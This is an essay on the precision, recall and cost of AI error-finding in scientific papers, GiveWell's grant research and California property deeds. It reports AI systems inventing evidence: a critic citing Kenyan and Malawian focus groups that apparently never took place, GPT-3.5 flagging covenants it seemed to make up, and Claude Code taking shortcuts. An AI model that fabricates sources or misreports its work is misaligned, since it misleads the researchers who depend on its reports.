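Findings per NeurIPS paper rose 55%, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. They also rose at ICLR, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR, from 5.0 in 2022–23 to 5.5 in 2025.

The doubts about precision and recall don't affect this trend if both stayed the same from year to year. A checker that always finds 30% of mistakes will find twice as many when there are twice as many. To account for the whole NeurIPS increase, precision would have had to fall from 83% to 54%, or recall rise by more than half.

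GPT-5's precision may have been somewhat lower on the newest papers. OpenAI gives September 2024 as the end of the model's training data, so it wasn't trained on the NeurIPS papers of 2025. It may have misread more of their notation and rejected more facts that were new to it. Bianchi and colleagues don't report precision by year.

Longer files explain part of the rise. NeurIPS didn't require authors to put appendices in the main file until 2024–2025, when the change gave GPT-5 more pages to search for mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on only the first ten pages of each paper, and findings still increased. Mistakes in NeurIPS papers have probably become more common, but not necessarily by 55%. Reviewers could settle this by checking the same number of findings from each year without knowing which year each finding came from.

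### Planted errors

Planting errors is the usual way to measure recall. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives a simple example. A paper reports a 2.25-fold speed-up in both its abstract and its results, and the tester changes the figure in the abstract to 2.5. A careful reader can find the contradiction without outside information.

The score depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are to find. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to make them hard to find. They took 623 papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference, and had GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims. The models then rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. The benchmark has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

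A model may return up to ten excerpts, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best, but its excerpts included only 39.1% of the planted errors, and its top-ranked excerpt contained a planted error 9% of the time. It typically returned eight or nine excerpts, so a reader would have to check about 22 excerpts for each planted error found. Some of the other excerpts may have contained mistakes already in the original papers.

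These scores are low partly because of how Xi and colleagues selected the errors. They first discarded errors that the model that inserted them considered too easy. The same model then searched the altered paper in a fresh session, and they discarded any error it found. GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 of its own errors that reached this stage. Its 39.1% is therefore its recall on unusually difficult errors.

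In the final test, GPT-5 found 31% of its own previously missed errors. The final scoring was more lenient, but models also find different things each time they read a document.

### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of real errors rather than planted ones. Readers had reported the errors on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published papers, or authors had given them as the reason for withdrawing a paper from the public archive arXiv. SPOT includes only errors that the papers' authors had admitted, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. Of these errors, 32 led to a retraction and 59 to a published correction.

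OpenAI's o3 had the best results on SPOT, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Both are far below GPT-5's results in *To Err Is Human*, though the model was not the only difference between the tests. Of the 91 errors in SPOT, 27 were duplicated or manipulated images, and o3 found none of them. It found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs when it had four attempts.

The scoring also lowers measured precision, because SPOT counts every finding that isn't on its list as false, and most of its papers have only one listed error. Suppose GPT-5 produced 4.66 findings per paper on SPOT, of which 83% were real mistakes, and found 60% of the listed errors. Only about 0.66 findings per paper would count as correct, so its measured precision would be 14%.

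To check for this problem, Son and colleagues asked experts to examine what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported about two of the papers. The experts found only one real mistake that was missing from the list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. In one false claim, o3 said that a chemistry paper contradicted itself about the concentration of an acid, when one number applied before mixing and the other after. The older models clearly made many false claims, but two papers are too few to show how much the scoring rule distorts the result for all 83.

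A model's measured success at finding errors can depend heavily on the grader. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 withdrawn papers and let them report up to five problems in each. Two of the tested models, o3 and a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged whether the reports matched the authors' reasons for withdrawal. When both judges had to agree, o3 was credited with finding the right error in 48.2% of the papers. For the same reports, the score was 50.2% with the o3 judge alone and 80.4% with the Gemini judge alone. The Gemini judge sometimes accepted a match without good evidence. In one case, the stated reason for withdrawal was an error in equation 13, and a model had criticised an equation without a number. The Gemini judge rated it "extremely likely" that the two were the same.

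| Model | Test | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Bianchi and colleagues | Planted by the researchers | 60% |
| GPT-5 | Xi and colleagues | Planted by models, easy ones removed | 39% |
| o3 | Son and colleagues | Admitted by authors, including image errors | 21% |
| o3 | Zhang and Abernethy | Given by authors as the reason for withdrawal | 48% |

A recall figure is therefore useful for comparing tools on the same test, but not for predicting how they will do on a new collection of papers. To estimate how a tool will do on her journal's papers, an editor should plant errors in some of them and have people grade the tool's output.

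### How the models of 2026 do

Newer models find more of SPOT's errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of them, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. A single call to the model found 55.2%. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model, found 89.7% (26 of 29).

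PAT divides a paper into overlapping segments and gives the densest ones the most computing time. Separate agents review the segments with access to the full paper, and a final agent merges their reports and searches Google to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist. This design avoids a problem with running a model ten times and giving a person all the output. If each run produces ten findings and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, the person has to read about 100 findings to find it.

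Jayaram and colleagues compare their results with o3's 21.1%, which makes the progress look greater than it was. That figure covers all of SPOT, including the images, and comes from a stricter grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a fairer comparison. It found 36.4% of SPOT's equation and proof errors in four attempts, while its successor found 55.2% in one. But these two results still come from different graders and somewhat different papers. PAT's web searches could also have turned up a public withdrawal notice. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web access for that reason. The SPOT test also doesn't show how many false positives came with PAT's 26 correct findings.

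Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers that were too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The choice of model made the largest difference. With a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

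Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by reading alone, and 91% when it could write and run programs. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, fetches the papers an author cites and compares them with the author's claims. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. In machine learning papers this advantage disappeared, apparently because the models had already learned the literature.

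Zubeldia and colleagues also ran each system on unaltered copies, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. These rates aren't comparable to the 17% of findings that reviewers rejected in *To Err Is Human*, because models and automated calculations judged the findings in Zubeldia's study and counted only definite claims of error.

Psychology papers contain less mathematics, and the hardest errors to find in them were omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. His first set was too easy to distinguish the systems, so he made harder errors, some by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100, and the weakest system, a commercial review tool, found 30. Litvak notes that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which covered eight subject areas, had a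 similar best score of 71.6%.

Together, Litvak's systems found 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. A reader can sometimes catch a wrong number because it contradicts another number in the paper, but to notice a missing sentence, the reader has to know that it should have been there.

Combining systems produces many more comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, at about four cents in model fees for each. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, so the extra 22 errors came with 3,129 extra comments, or 142 for each error. Many must be duplicates that software could merge, and a few well-chosen systems would provide most of the gain. Litvak didn't check how many comments were correct, so the precision is unknown.

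### The cost to the accused author

A false report about a paper wastes time, as one about curl does, but it can also damage a scientist's reputation, particularly if it appears in public beside her name. With 4.66 findings per paper and 83% precision, 58% of papers would have at least one false finding if the false findings were spread at random. Posting every finding would therefore attach a false accusation to more than half of the papers, although most of the accusations would be minor.

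The Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to look for errors in scientific papers, is named after a study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study multiplied 7,000 by 60 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made an exposure of less than a tenth of the safe limit seem close to the limit. Anyone can confirm that mistake in seconds, and correcting it publicly is fair to the authors. The Black Spatula Project contacted authors privately about its findings. YesNoError, a similar project, listed papers with suspected errors on a public website, often before a person had checked them.

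Posting a suspected error publicly at once can warn other researchers who may be relying on the paper, and it lets many people share the checking. Authors can also ignore a private message. But an accusation can spread faster than its correction, and labeling it "unverified" may not protect the author if readers assume it must be partly true.

A simple calculation favours checking first. Let *D* be the harm that a false public accusation does to an author. Posting an unchecked finding does expected harm of (1 − *p*)*D*, and a check that costs *c* prevents it. The check is worthwhile if

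(1 − *p*)*D* > *c*.

At 83% precision, *D* only has to exceed $71 for a ten-minute check at $72 an hour to be worthwhile. That is about the cost of an hour of the author's time to write a reply. If the finding concerns a proof that takes an expert four hours to check, *D* has to exceed about $1,700, which damage to the author's reputation easily could. However, whoever posts the finding without checking it saves *c*, while the author suffers *D* if it is wrong. Careless vulnerability reports similarly save the sender work and create it for the maintainer.

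The choice of model matters here too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals with the judgements of 45 scientists. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% but raised only 27% of the points on the human list, while Claude Opus models had a precision of 71% to 76% and raised 38% to 39%. Many of those points were matters of judgement, so the figures don't apply to objective mistakes. Still, someone who intends to publish accusations should prefer the more precise model, while an author checking her own draft may prefer one that raises more of the points human reviewers would.

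Bianchi and colleagues protected authors by paraphrasing the faulty passages and leaving out the papers' titles. That is enough for a study of how common mistakes are, but it doesn't warn the papers' readers. Writing to the authors privately would reach the people who can check the finding fastest, but they also have a reason to deny the mistake or delay. An independent expert should therefore be able to confirm a serious mistake and make it public if the authors don't respond.

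### Checking before publication

Conferences and journals have mostly used AI to check papers before publication. Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines of STOC 2026, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, and ICML 2026. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers, and only the authors saw the results.

In a follow-up survey, 11.6% of STOC respondents and 35.4% of ICML respondents said that PAT had found a significant theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. One author described a simple bug that the team had missed for months and that forced them to change or add seven or eight pages. But only 857 authors replied, and those whom PAT had helped may have been more likely to reply. If PAT found no such errors for the authors who didn't reply, it found them in about 6% of all the papers.

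Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of the ICML respondents said that PAT's feedback was mostly or entirely factual, yet more than 90% in both groups found it mostly or very helpful. Error-prone feedback can still help because an author knows her own proof and can dismiss a bad criticism privately in a few minutes. She does the checking herself and benefits directly when a criticism is right.

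Once AI findings enter the formal review, a false one can lead a conference to reject an author's paper. AAAI, an AI conference, gave every paper submitted to its main track in 2026 a clearly labelled AI review. According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced they will add assessments by Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to their journals' submission process.

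When AI reviews are labeled, authors and editors at least know what they are reading. The company Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules. Jayaram and colleagues warn that reviewers who hide their use of AI may defend false criticisms to protect their reputations. They suggest that conferences openly allow AI tools and let authors flag points they believe a model invented.

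Private checks before submission could make reviewers' work harder in one respect. Obvious mistakes have long helped reviewers recognise careless work. If authors use AI to remove them, weak papers will look more like strong ones, and reviewers will have to read further to tell them apart.

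## GiveWell: criticisms that only an expert can judge

GiveWell recommends grants to health programmes in poor countries and looks for those that do the most good per dollar. Its researchers estimate this with cost-effectiveness models, which are large spreadsheets that combine trial results, costs, disease rates and many judgements. A wrong formula in such a spreadsheet has a definite correction, as did the mistakes GPT-5 found in research papers. But a critic may object that the spreadsheet leaves out something important or relies on trials from another era. A specialist then has to decide whether the objection is sound and whether it would change the estimate enough to matter.

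Between May and September 2025, GiveWell had AI models criticise its research in six areas of grantmaking. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), about 85% of the criticisms were unhelpful because they were based on misunderstandings of the research or seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions.

GiveWell already knew from a human review that good criticism could be very valuable. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes the 2023 review, in which about five researchers spent two weeks full-time on each of its four top charities, or roughly 1,600 hours in total, not counting help from colleagues and outside experts. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. One mistake was trusting a single source for death rates. For malaria deaths among young children in Chad, a UN estimate was about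 2.5 times as high as the one GiveWell used.

GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that the review led GiveWell to make about $37 million in grants in 2024 that it wouldn't otherwise have made, and not to make about $20 million in grants that it otherwise would have. At $72 an hour, the 1,600 hours would have cost about $115,000. GiveWell doesn't have enough staff to examine every programme this thoroughly, so it wanted to know whether AI could do some of the work.

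### From 30 candidates to 15 criticisms

At first, researchers gave a model a published report and asked for criticisms. The model often repeated concerns that the report already discussed, raised academic points that made no difference to the estimates, or exaggerated. The researchers then developed a longer procedure by trial and error.

ChatGPT 5 Pro first searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. The researchers gave this to a second AI, together with GiveWell's published report and internal material such as grant documents and transcripts of calls with experts. They told the second AI to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms without filtering them, then check whether the report already covered each one, judge how much it could affect cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. To encourage less obvious ideas, they also asked how someone from the target community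 would explain why the programme wouldn't work.

Specialists in each area reviewed the result. Preparing the material and running the prompts took about 15 minutes, and the review took about an hour. GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro as the critic, and found ChatGPT the most consistently useful. GiveWell says in a forum post about the experiment that it is uncertain which parts of the prompt helped and which may have hurt.

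| Area | Criticisms | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three runs, total not stated | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

Leaving out seasonal malaria medicine, the specialists thought 14 of about 85 criticisms (16%) worth pursuing, but only six (7%) were new to them.

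### What a useful criticism costs

If 15% of 15 criticisms are useful, a 75-minute session produces 2.25 useful ones, or about 33 minutes of work for each. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%, which would cut the time to about 17 minutes. At $72 an hour, the cost of each useful criticism would fall from $40 to $20. GiveWell hadn't systematically repeated the test and did not consider the improvement large enough to change how its researchers work.

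These costs are very low for an organisation that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But "useful" means only that a specialist thought the criticism deserved investigation. A criticism that passes GiveWell's review is still unconfirmed, whereas a finding that passed Mozilla's test was usually a confirmed error. Investigating the criticism can take much longer than the review did.

One question about seasonal malaria medicine could be identified in an hour at a desk but required a field study to answer. A health worker watches the child take the first of three daily doses, and the parents give the other two at home. The AI suggested checking blood samples to see whether children had really taken the later doses, because parents' answers may be unreliable. GiveWell had already thought of this, and by August 2026 it was funding such blood tests in Burkina Faso.

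The cost formula therefore needs a second stage. Let *t* be the time to review one criticism, *u* the share worth pursuing, *i* the time to investigate one of those, and *k* the share of investigations that change a grant. The time spent per changed grant is

(*t*/*u* + *i*)/*k*.

GiveWell's *t* is about five minutes, including the preparation. Suppose each investigation takes 20 hours and one in ten changes a grant. Each changed grant then takes about 206 hours of work when the useful share, *u*, is 15%, and 203 hours when it is 30%. Doubling *u* saves only about three hours because nearly all the time goes into the investigations, so choosing which criticisms to investigate matters far more.

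Even 206 hours may be a good investment. If the change moves $5 million to a programme that does 10% more good per dollar, it is worth about $500,000, while the work costs about $15,000. With these numbers, the search would break even if about one in 340 investigations changed a grant. However, GiveWell doesn't expect AI criticism to cause major changes in its grantmaking, and in its write-up it names no grant that changed as a result.

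### Water chlorination: four criticisms, one of them new

GiveWell funds programmes that help people disinfect their drinking water with chlorine. Its water specialists picked out four of the AI's criticisms, but only one was new to them. The AI said none of the trials measuring chlorination's effect on deaths had taken place in a severe flood year. Floods and heavy rain wash soil into the water, and chlorine works less well in cloudy water. GiveWell had not verified the AI's claim but wanted to learn whether programmes adjust the dose when water is cloudy.

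The specialists were already planning to look into the other three. One concerned harmful chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. Another was that GiveWell's spreadsheet records only whether treated water contains chlorine, while disinfection depends on the concentration multiplied by the contact time. Half a milligram per litre for 60 minutes can kill as many germs as one milligram per litre for 30 minutes. A weaker dose left for longer might therefore protect people just as well, and more of them might drink the water, because people dislike a strong taste of chlorine. The last criticism was that giving away chlorine might discourage local officials from investing in piped water.

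The three familiar criticisms served as a small test of the tool's recall, much like planted errors. Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, says that such criticisms were neither in the material the AI received nor in GiveWell's public writing on the topics, so the AI can't simply have copied them. But the specialists learned nothing new from them. The 75 minutes spent on chlorination produced one new idea, at a cost of $90 rather than $20 or $40.

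### A sound concern with invented evidence

To support its point about piped water, the AI cited focus groups it said were held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024. When researchers asked for details, it could not back up the claim, and a quick literature search found no such groups. GiveWell still thought it plausible that chlorination could delay piped water. People could lose a lot from a delay of even two years, so the researchers planned to ask local officials and experts about it.

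The invented crash report that curl received was worthless once a maintainer saw that the function didn't exist, because its whole claim was about that function. The claim about piped water doesn't depend on the focus groups in the same way, since officials might well put off building pipes even if nobody held a focus group about it.

A reviewer who rejects every criticism with a false citation will therefore lose some good ones, but trusting the citation means treating a guess as an established problem. It is more sensible to ignore the invented evidence and consider how likely the concern would seem without it. The piped water criticism still raises a reasonable question, which has no answer yet.

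Judging the two separately also saves time if the specialist considers the concern first. A forum reader complained that the AI had given no sources for its point about cloudy water. Phillips replied that asking for many citations at the start had led to worse criticisms, presumably because the prompt then contained too many instructions. Researchers instead asked for sources only when a criticism seemed credible. A specialist who has an hour for 15 criticisms spends about four minutes on each, probably less than it would take to track down the citations. Looking up sources first would waste effort on the 85% of criticisms that she will reject.

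### Why the AI couldn't filter its own criticisms

The prompt told the AI to remove familiar or unimportant criticisms, but most of those it kept were still unhelpful. GiveWell found that the AI was no help in filtering its own results.

The AI probably lacked the information it needed to judge whether a criticism matters. That requires knowing which number in the spreadsheet the criticism affects and how much the result depends on that number. GiveWell's most complex spreadsheets often have more than 1,500 lines and ten tabs, and Phillips reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, took shortcuts or ran out of room when he tried to convert them into databases. The critic still gave precise estimates with no solid basis, such as a 15% to 25% reduction in cost-effectiveness. It had to rank its criticisms by importance, so it may well have used guesses like these to choose which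 15 to keep.

The AI also criticized data sources that GiveWell doesn't use. Someone who works with the spreadsheet every week can dismiss such a criticism immediately, but an outsider or a second AI with the same documents can't.

### Syphilis and bed nets

The AI was more helpful on syphilis, which GiveWell had studied less. Syphilis in pregnancy can harm both mother and baby, and GiveWell funds programmes that test and treat pregnant women. The AI pointed out that false positives could be a problem where the disease is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 women have syphilis, and the test detects all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. That gives 20 true positives and 49 false ones, so 71% of the women who test positive don't have syphilis. GiveWell hadn't modelled how that share changes from place to place.

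The AI also found studies that the researchers hadn't read. It cited research in which fewer than 20% of male partners came for treatment, which matters because an untreated partner can reinfect the woman. GiveWell had already considered reinfection but hadn't looked closely at how many partners came for treatment. Its later literature review found more studies, which the AI had missed.

Bed nets are among the programmes GiveWell knows best, and the AI rarely raised anything about them that its researchers hadn't considered. Its one new criticism was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to nets. The AI raised two new criticisms on syphilis, but two against one is weak evidence of a difference. The researchers' opinion is stronger evidence, because they read all the output and know what GiveWell has already covered in each area.

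Phillips attributes the difference to the AI being good at finding published research and comparing it with GiveWell's report, but much weaker at original thought. The method therefore works best when there is a large literature that GiveWell hasn't fully read. GiveWell has read most of the literature on bed nets, and there is less to find on malaria vaccines, which are fairly new.

This limits the value of the method, because GiveWell has most closely studied the programmes that receive the most money. It has directed more than $380 million to bed nets since 2014 and almost $30 million to syphilis programmes. Making this money go 1% further would be worth about $3.8 million for nets and $300,000 for syphilis. But GiveWell can't justify a long human review of every small programme, so 75 minutes with an AI may be the only outside criticism some of them get.

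### Was the pipeline at fault?

An AI architect who posts as Tsondo thought GiveWell had blamed the wrong thing. Tsondo (2026), in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, argues that the models were good enough, but that GiveWell had given one model too much material and asked it to do everything in a single pass. He built a system with six stages, using only GiveWell's public documents:

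1. One agent divides the research into separate topics.
2. Investigators each propose criticisms on one topic. They receive a note on which data GiveWell uses and what it has already adjusted for.
3. A verifier looks for real evidence and checks every citation and factual claim.
4. Another agent runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much each criticism could change the result.
5. A pair of agents argues over the criticisms that remain.
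6. A final agent writes the report.

The design addresses the faults that GiveWell described. Investigators don't cite evidence, so they have less opportunity to invent it, and the impact estimates come from the spreadsheet. On water chlorination, the system produced 31 criticisms. The verifier passed 30, and 28 of those survived the debate. Tsondo reports no invented citations and model fees of about $30.

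Tsondo compares his success rate of about 90% with GiveWell's 15% to 30%, but the two numbers measure different things. GiveWell's is the share of criticisms that its specialists thought worth pursuing, while his is the share that his own agents approved. At Contrast Security, security engineers reviewed the findings that a panel of models had approved and judged half of them false. Tsondo says his filters may be too lenient.

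Tsondo's later results make that more likely. In comments on GiveWell's post, he gives rates of 84% for water, 82% for seasonal malaria medicine and 100% for bed nets. GiveWell's specialists thought AI had little to add on bed nets, so the 100% rate suggests that the filters test whether a criticism is defensible, not whether it is useful to GiveWell.

His system rated four water criticisms critical, including that chlorine works poorly against *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. GiveWell's original AI output had also raised this, but without a verified source. The water specialists did not include it among their four, perhaps because they had already allowed for it or thought it unimportant.

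Tsondo also found that GiveWell's spreadsheets use fixed numbers for things that change over time, such as how many people keep using chlorine. He acknowledges that this may be a deliberate choice. Modeling those changes would make the spreadsheets more complex, and GiveWell's human reviewers had complained in 2023 that they were already too complex, which they thought had caused at least two errors. So a criticism can be correct even when acting on it would make the research worse, and judging whether it would takes someone who knows why GiveWell built the spreadsheets as it did.

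The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the pipeline, because GiveWell's published results came mainly from ChatGPT and Tsondo used Claude. When a reader raised this objection, Tsondo answered that any decent model would have done as well. Running his pipeline with ChatGPT 5 Pro would test that claim.

Neither Tsondo nor GiveWell has reported any assessment of his criticisms by GiveWell's specialists. At four minutes each, the specialists could review his 31 water criticisms mixed with GiveWell's original 15 in about three hours, without knowing which system wrote which. Phillips replied to the post and offered a call. He said that GiveWell had since built its own multi-agent system, in which most agents play different kinds of critic and others control quality, and that it performed better than the original. That supports Tsondo's general point about design, but Phillips gave no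 figures.

### The missing comparison

The forum reader who complained about missing sources also asked GiveWell to consider what its researchers could have learned by spending the same time reading the literature themselves. GiveWell hasn't tested this rigorously. Phillips's impression was that AI was worth the time for syphilis and family planning but not for bed nets or vaccinations.

Without that test, 17 or 33 minutes per useful criticism is hard to interpret. A specialist might find two good objections in 75 minutes of reading, and she would also understand the studies behind them. The 2023 review took about 114 hours for each of its 14 issues, so AI looks much faster, but those researchers had worked through the evidence, and their findings changed millions of dollars in grants. GiveWell could have some specialists read unaided for 75 minutes and others review AI criticisms, then count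 how many points from each group still seem important after investigation.

Phillips expected a first pass by AI to be worthwhile for almost every programme by the end of 2026. In a podcast recorded on 21 August 2026, GiveWell reported "more limited success" with AI criticism than with using AI to check its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets for errors. It had trained a model to check the spreadsheets, and with human oversight the model catches errors that staff used to find through tedious review. GiveWell gave no success rate for either use. Spreadsheet errors are probably easier to check because a colleague can often confirm one by opening the cell and reading the formula.

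## Property deeds and Wikipedia: searching whole collections

GiveWell's specialists could read 15 criticisms of a programme in about an hour, but a county archive or an encyclopedia is so large that even a tool that rarely raises a false alarm can raise more of them than anyone has time to check. Two teams at Stanford University have searched collections of this size. One searched California property deeds for a single kind of unlawful clause, which a lawyer can recognise by reading the page. The other searched Wikipedia for any two statements that contradict each other, which leaves an editor to find out what is wrong.

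### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

In the first half of the 20th century, many American property deeds contained a racial covenant, a clause that barred people of certain races from buying, renting or living in the property. The clauses also applied to all later owners. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that courts could not enforce them, and the Fair Housing Act made them illegal in 1968, but the wording stayed in the records. California used to rely on homeowners to request corrections, and very few did. A 2021 state law requires all 58 counties to find the clauses and redact them.

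Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, has 84 million pages of property records. In late 2022, two employees read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants. At a minute per page, reading the whole archive would take 1.4 million hours. In *AI for scaling legal reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) describe working with the county to search 7.2 million pages by machine.

The county had only poor scans of these pages, so software first had to convert each image to text. It garbled some words, reading "Caucasian" as "Causasan". The researchers focused on deeds from 1902 to 1980 because the software couldn't read the handwriting in earlier ones, and later ones contain private data such as Social Security numbers.

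A language model then read the text of each page and quoted any covenant it found. Another program located the quotation in the original scan and drew a box around it, so a reviewer could go straight to the passage.

### Five ways to find a covenant

The researchers' simplest method was a keyword search for racial terms. It misses words that the scanning software has garbled, and it doesn't distinguish "white" as a race from "White" as a surname or street name. An approximate keyword search also matches words that share most of their letter sequences with a listed term. The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5, first with instructions alone and then with two examples of covenants.

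The fifth method used Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download and run. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of the task. They and a labelling company had marked the covenants in 3,801 pages from Santa Clara and other parts of the country. The researchers used about 80% of these pages for training and 739 others to test all five methods.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
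|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 91.3% | 97.1% | 28.9% |
| Approximate keyword search | 99.2% | 89.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3.5, instructions only | 99.3% | 77.1% | about 2% |
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 92.6% | 96.1% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 100% | 99.4% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of pages without a covenant that the method wrongly flagged. The "about 2%" is calculated from the other figures. The two examples helped GPT-3.5 find more covenants, but they also led it to report many that it appeared to have made up.

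GPT-3.5 was already an old model, and the researchers left out the stronger GPT-4 because of its price. A current general model might well match the fine-tuned one, but the small model would still be cheaper. Surani and colleagues estimate that searching all 7.2 million pages would cost $356 with the fine-tuned Mistral, $18,768 with GPT-3.5 and $65,998 with GPT-4 Turbo. Paying people the California minimum wage to read the pages would cost about $1.9 million.

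The $356 seems to leave out text recognition, which took 294 hours on four processors, longer than the week the model took. If the $356 paid for one processor for that week, the price was about $2 an hour, and text recognition would have added about $2,400. The total would still be less than 0.2% of the cost of reading by hand. Los Angeles County hired a private firm to do the same job over seven years for $8 million.

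### When almost every page is clean

About 70% of the test pages contained a covenant, compared with less than 0.2% of pages in the full collection. When covenants are that rare, even an excellent detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags.

Suppose a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate searches 1,000,000 pages, of which 2,000 (0.2%) contain a covenant. It finds 1,980 of those pages, but it also flags 9,980 of the 998,000 pages without a covenant. Its precision is 1,980 out of 11,960, or about 17%. On 1,000 test pages of which 700 contain a covenant, the same detector would make 693 correct findings and three false ones, a precision of 99.6%.

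If *π* is the share of pages with the fault (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the precision is

*p* = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

For a rare fault, precision depends mainly on how *f* compares with *π*. In the example, false alarms are five times as common as covenants, so only about one finding in six is right. To reach 50% precision, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%.

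By this formula, the keyword search that had 91% precision in the test would have less than 1% in the archive. The real figure would probably be higher, because the test pages without covenants included some that had fooled an earlier detector, and ordinary pages are easier to classify. Even so, a county that chose its method by test precision alone could leave its lawyers with an overwhelming number of false findings.

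The test also couldn't show that the fine-tuned model was good enough. The model raised no false alarms, but only about 200 of the test pages had no covenant. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% has about a 5% chance of raising none on 200 such pages. Over 7.2 million pages, a 1.5% rate would produce about 108,000 false alarms.

The researchers therefore had to check findings from the real search. Some false positives came from 1970s deeds with "fair housing" clauses, which forbid racial discrimination. The training data had no such clauses, and the model misclassified them as covenants. More than 90% of the false positives from these later decades had a confidence score below 75%, while no known covenant did. The researchers therefore discarded all findings below that score. They also removed findings that contained the phrase "fair housing".

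They then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining findings and found two false positives, a precision of 99% (95% confidence interval: 96.4% to 99.7%). At that rate, the approximately 8,600 flagged deeds would include about 86 false positives, or roughly one for every 80,000 pages searched.

### The lawyers' review

California law requires the county's lawyers to approve every redaction. The recorder's staff check each finding and send it to the lawyers, who can approve, correct or reject it. The county then records a redacted version and keeps the original, so historians can still study the covenant and the county can undo a mistake. By the time the study appeared, lawyers had confirmed more than 5,200 covenants.

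If the review takes ten minutes per deed at $72 an hour, checking 8,600 deeds costs about $103,000, far more than the computing. A false-alarm rate of 1% over the 7.2 million pages would add nearly 72,000 false positives, which would cost about $860,000 more to review. Labelling pages and training a specialised model therefore probably saved much more in legal work than it cost.

### Covenants that the model missed

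The lawyers can reject false positives, but they never see the covenants that the model misses. Once the county treats the archive as searched, nobody has much reason to read the unflagged pages again, so a missed covenant may stay in a deed until somebody buys the house.

A single missed page can affect a whole neighbourhood. One covenant covered all 196 homes in the Southgate area of Palo Alto. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, counted 412 such neighbourhood covenants covering 18,871 lots. Missed pages would also distort the historical record, which the researchers used to estimate that covenants applied to one in three of the county's properties in 1950.

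At the measured recall of 99.4%, the model would have missed only about 50 covenants. But the researchers had chosen many of their labelled pages by searching for words such as "Mongolian" and "Asiatic", so the test over-represented covenants with familiar wording on legible pages. That is probably also why the plain keyword search had such high recall. Some covenants never mention race. Surani and colleagues cite a Detroit covenant that barred buyers who "would be injurious to the locality", which Michigan's Supreme Court accepted as excluding African Americans.

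The county can estimate how many covenants remain by reading a random sample of the unflagged pages. Suppose its staff read 10,000 of them and find two covenants. At that rate of 0.02%, the 7.19 million unflagged pages would contain about 1,440 missed covenants, which lowers the recall to about 86%. Because this estimate is based on only two covenants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 170 missed covenants to 5,200.

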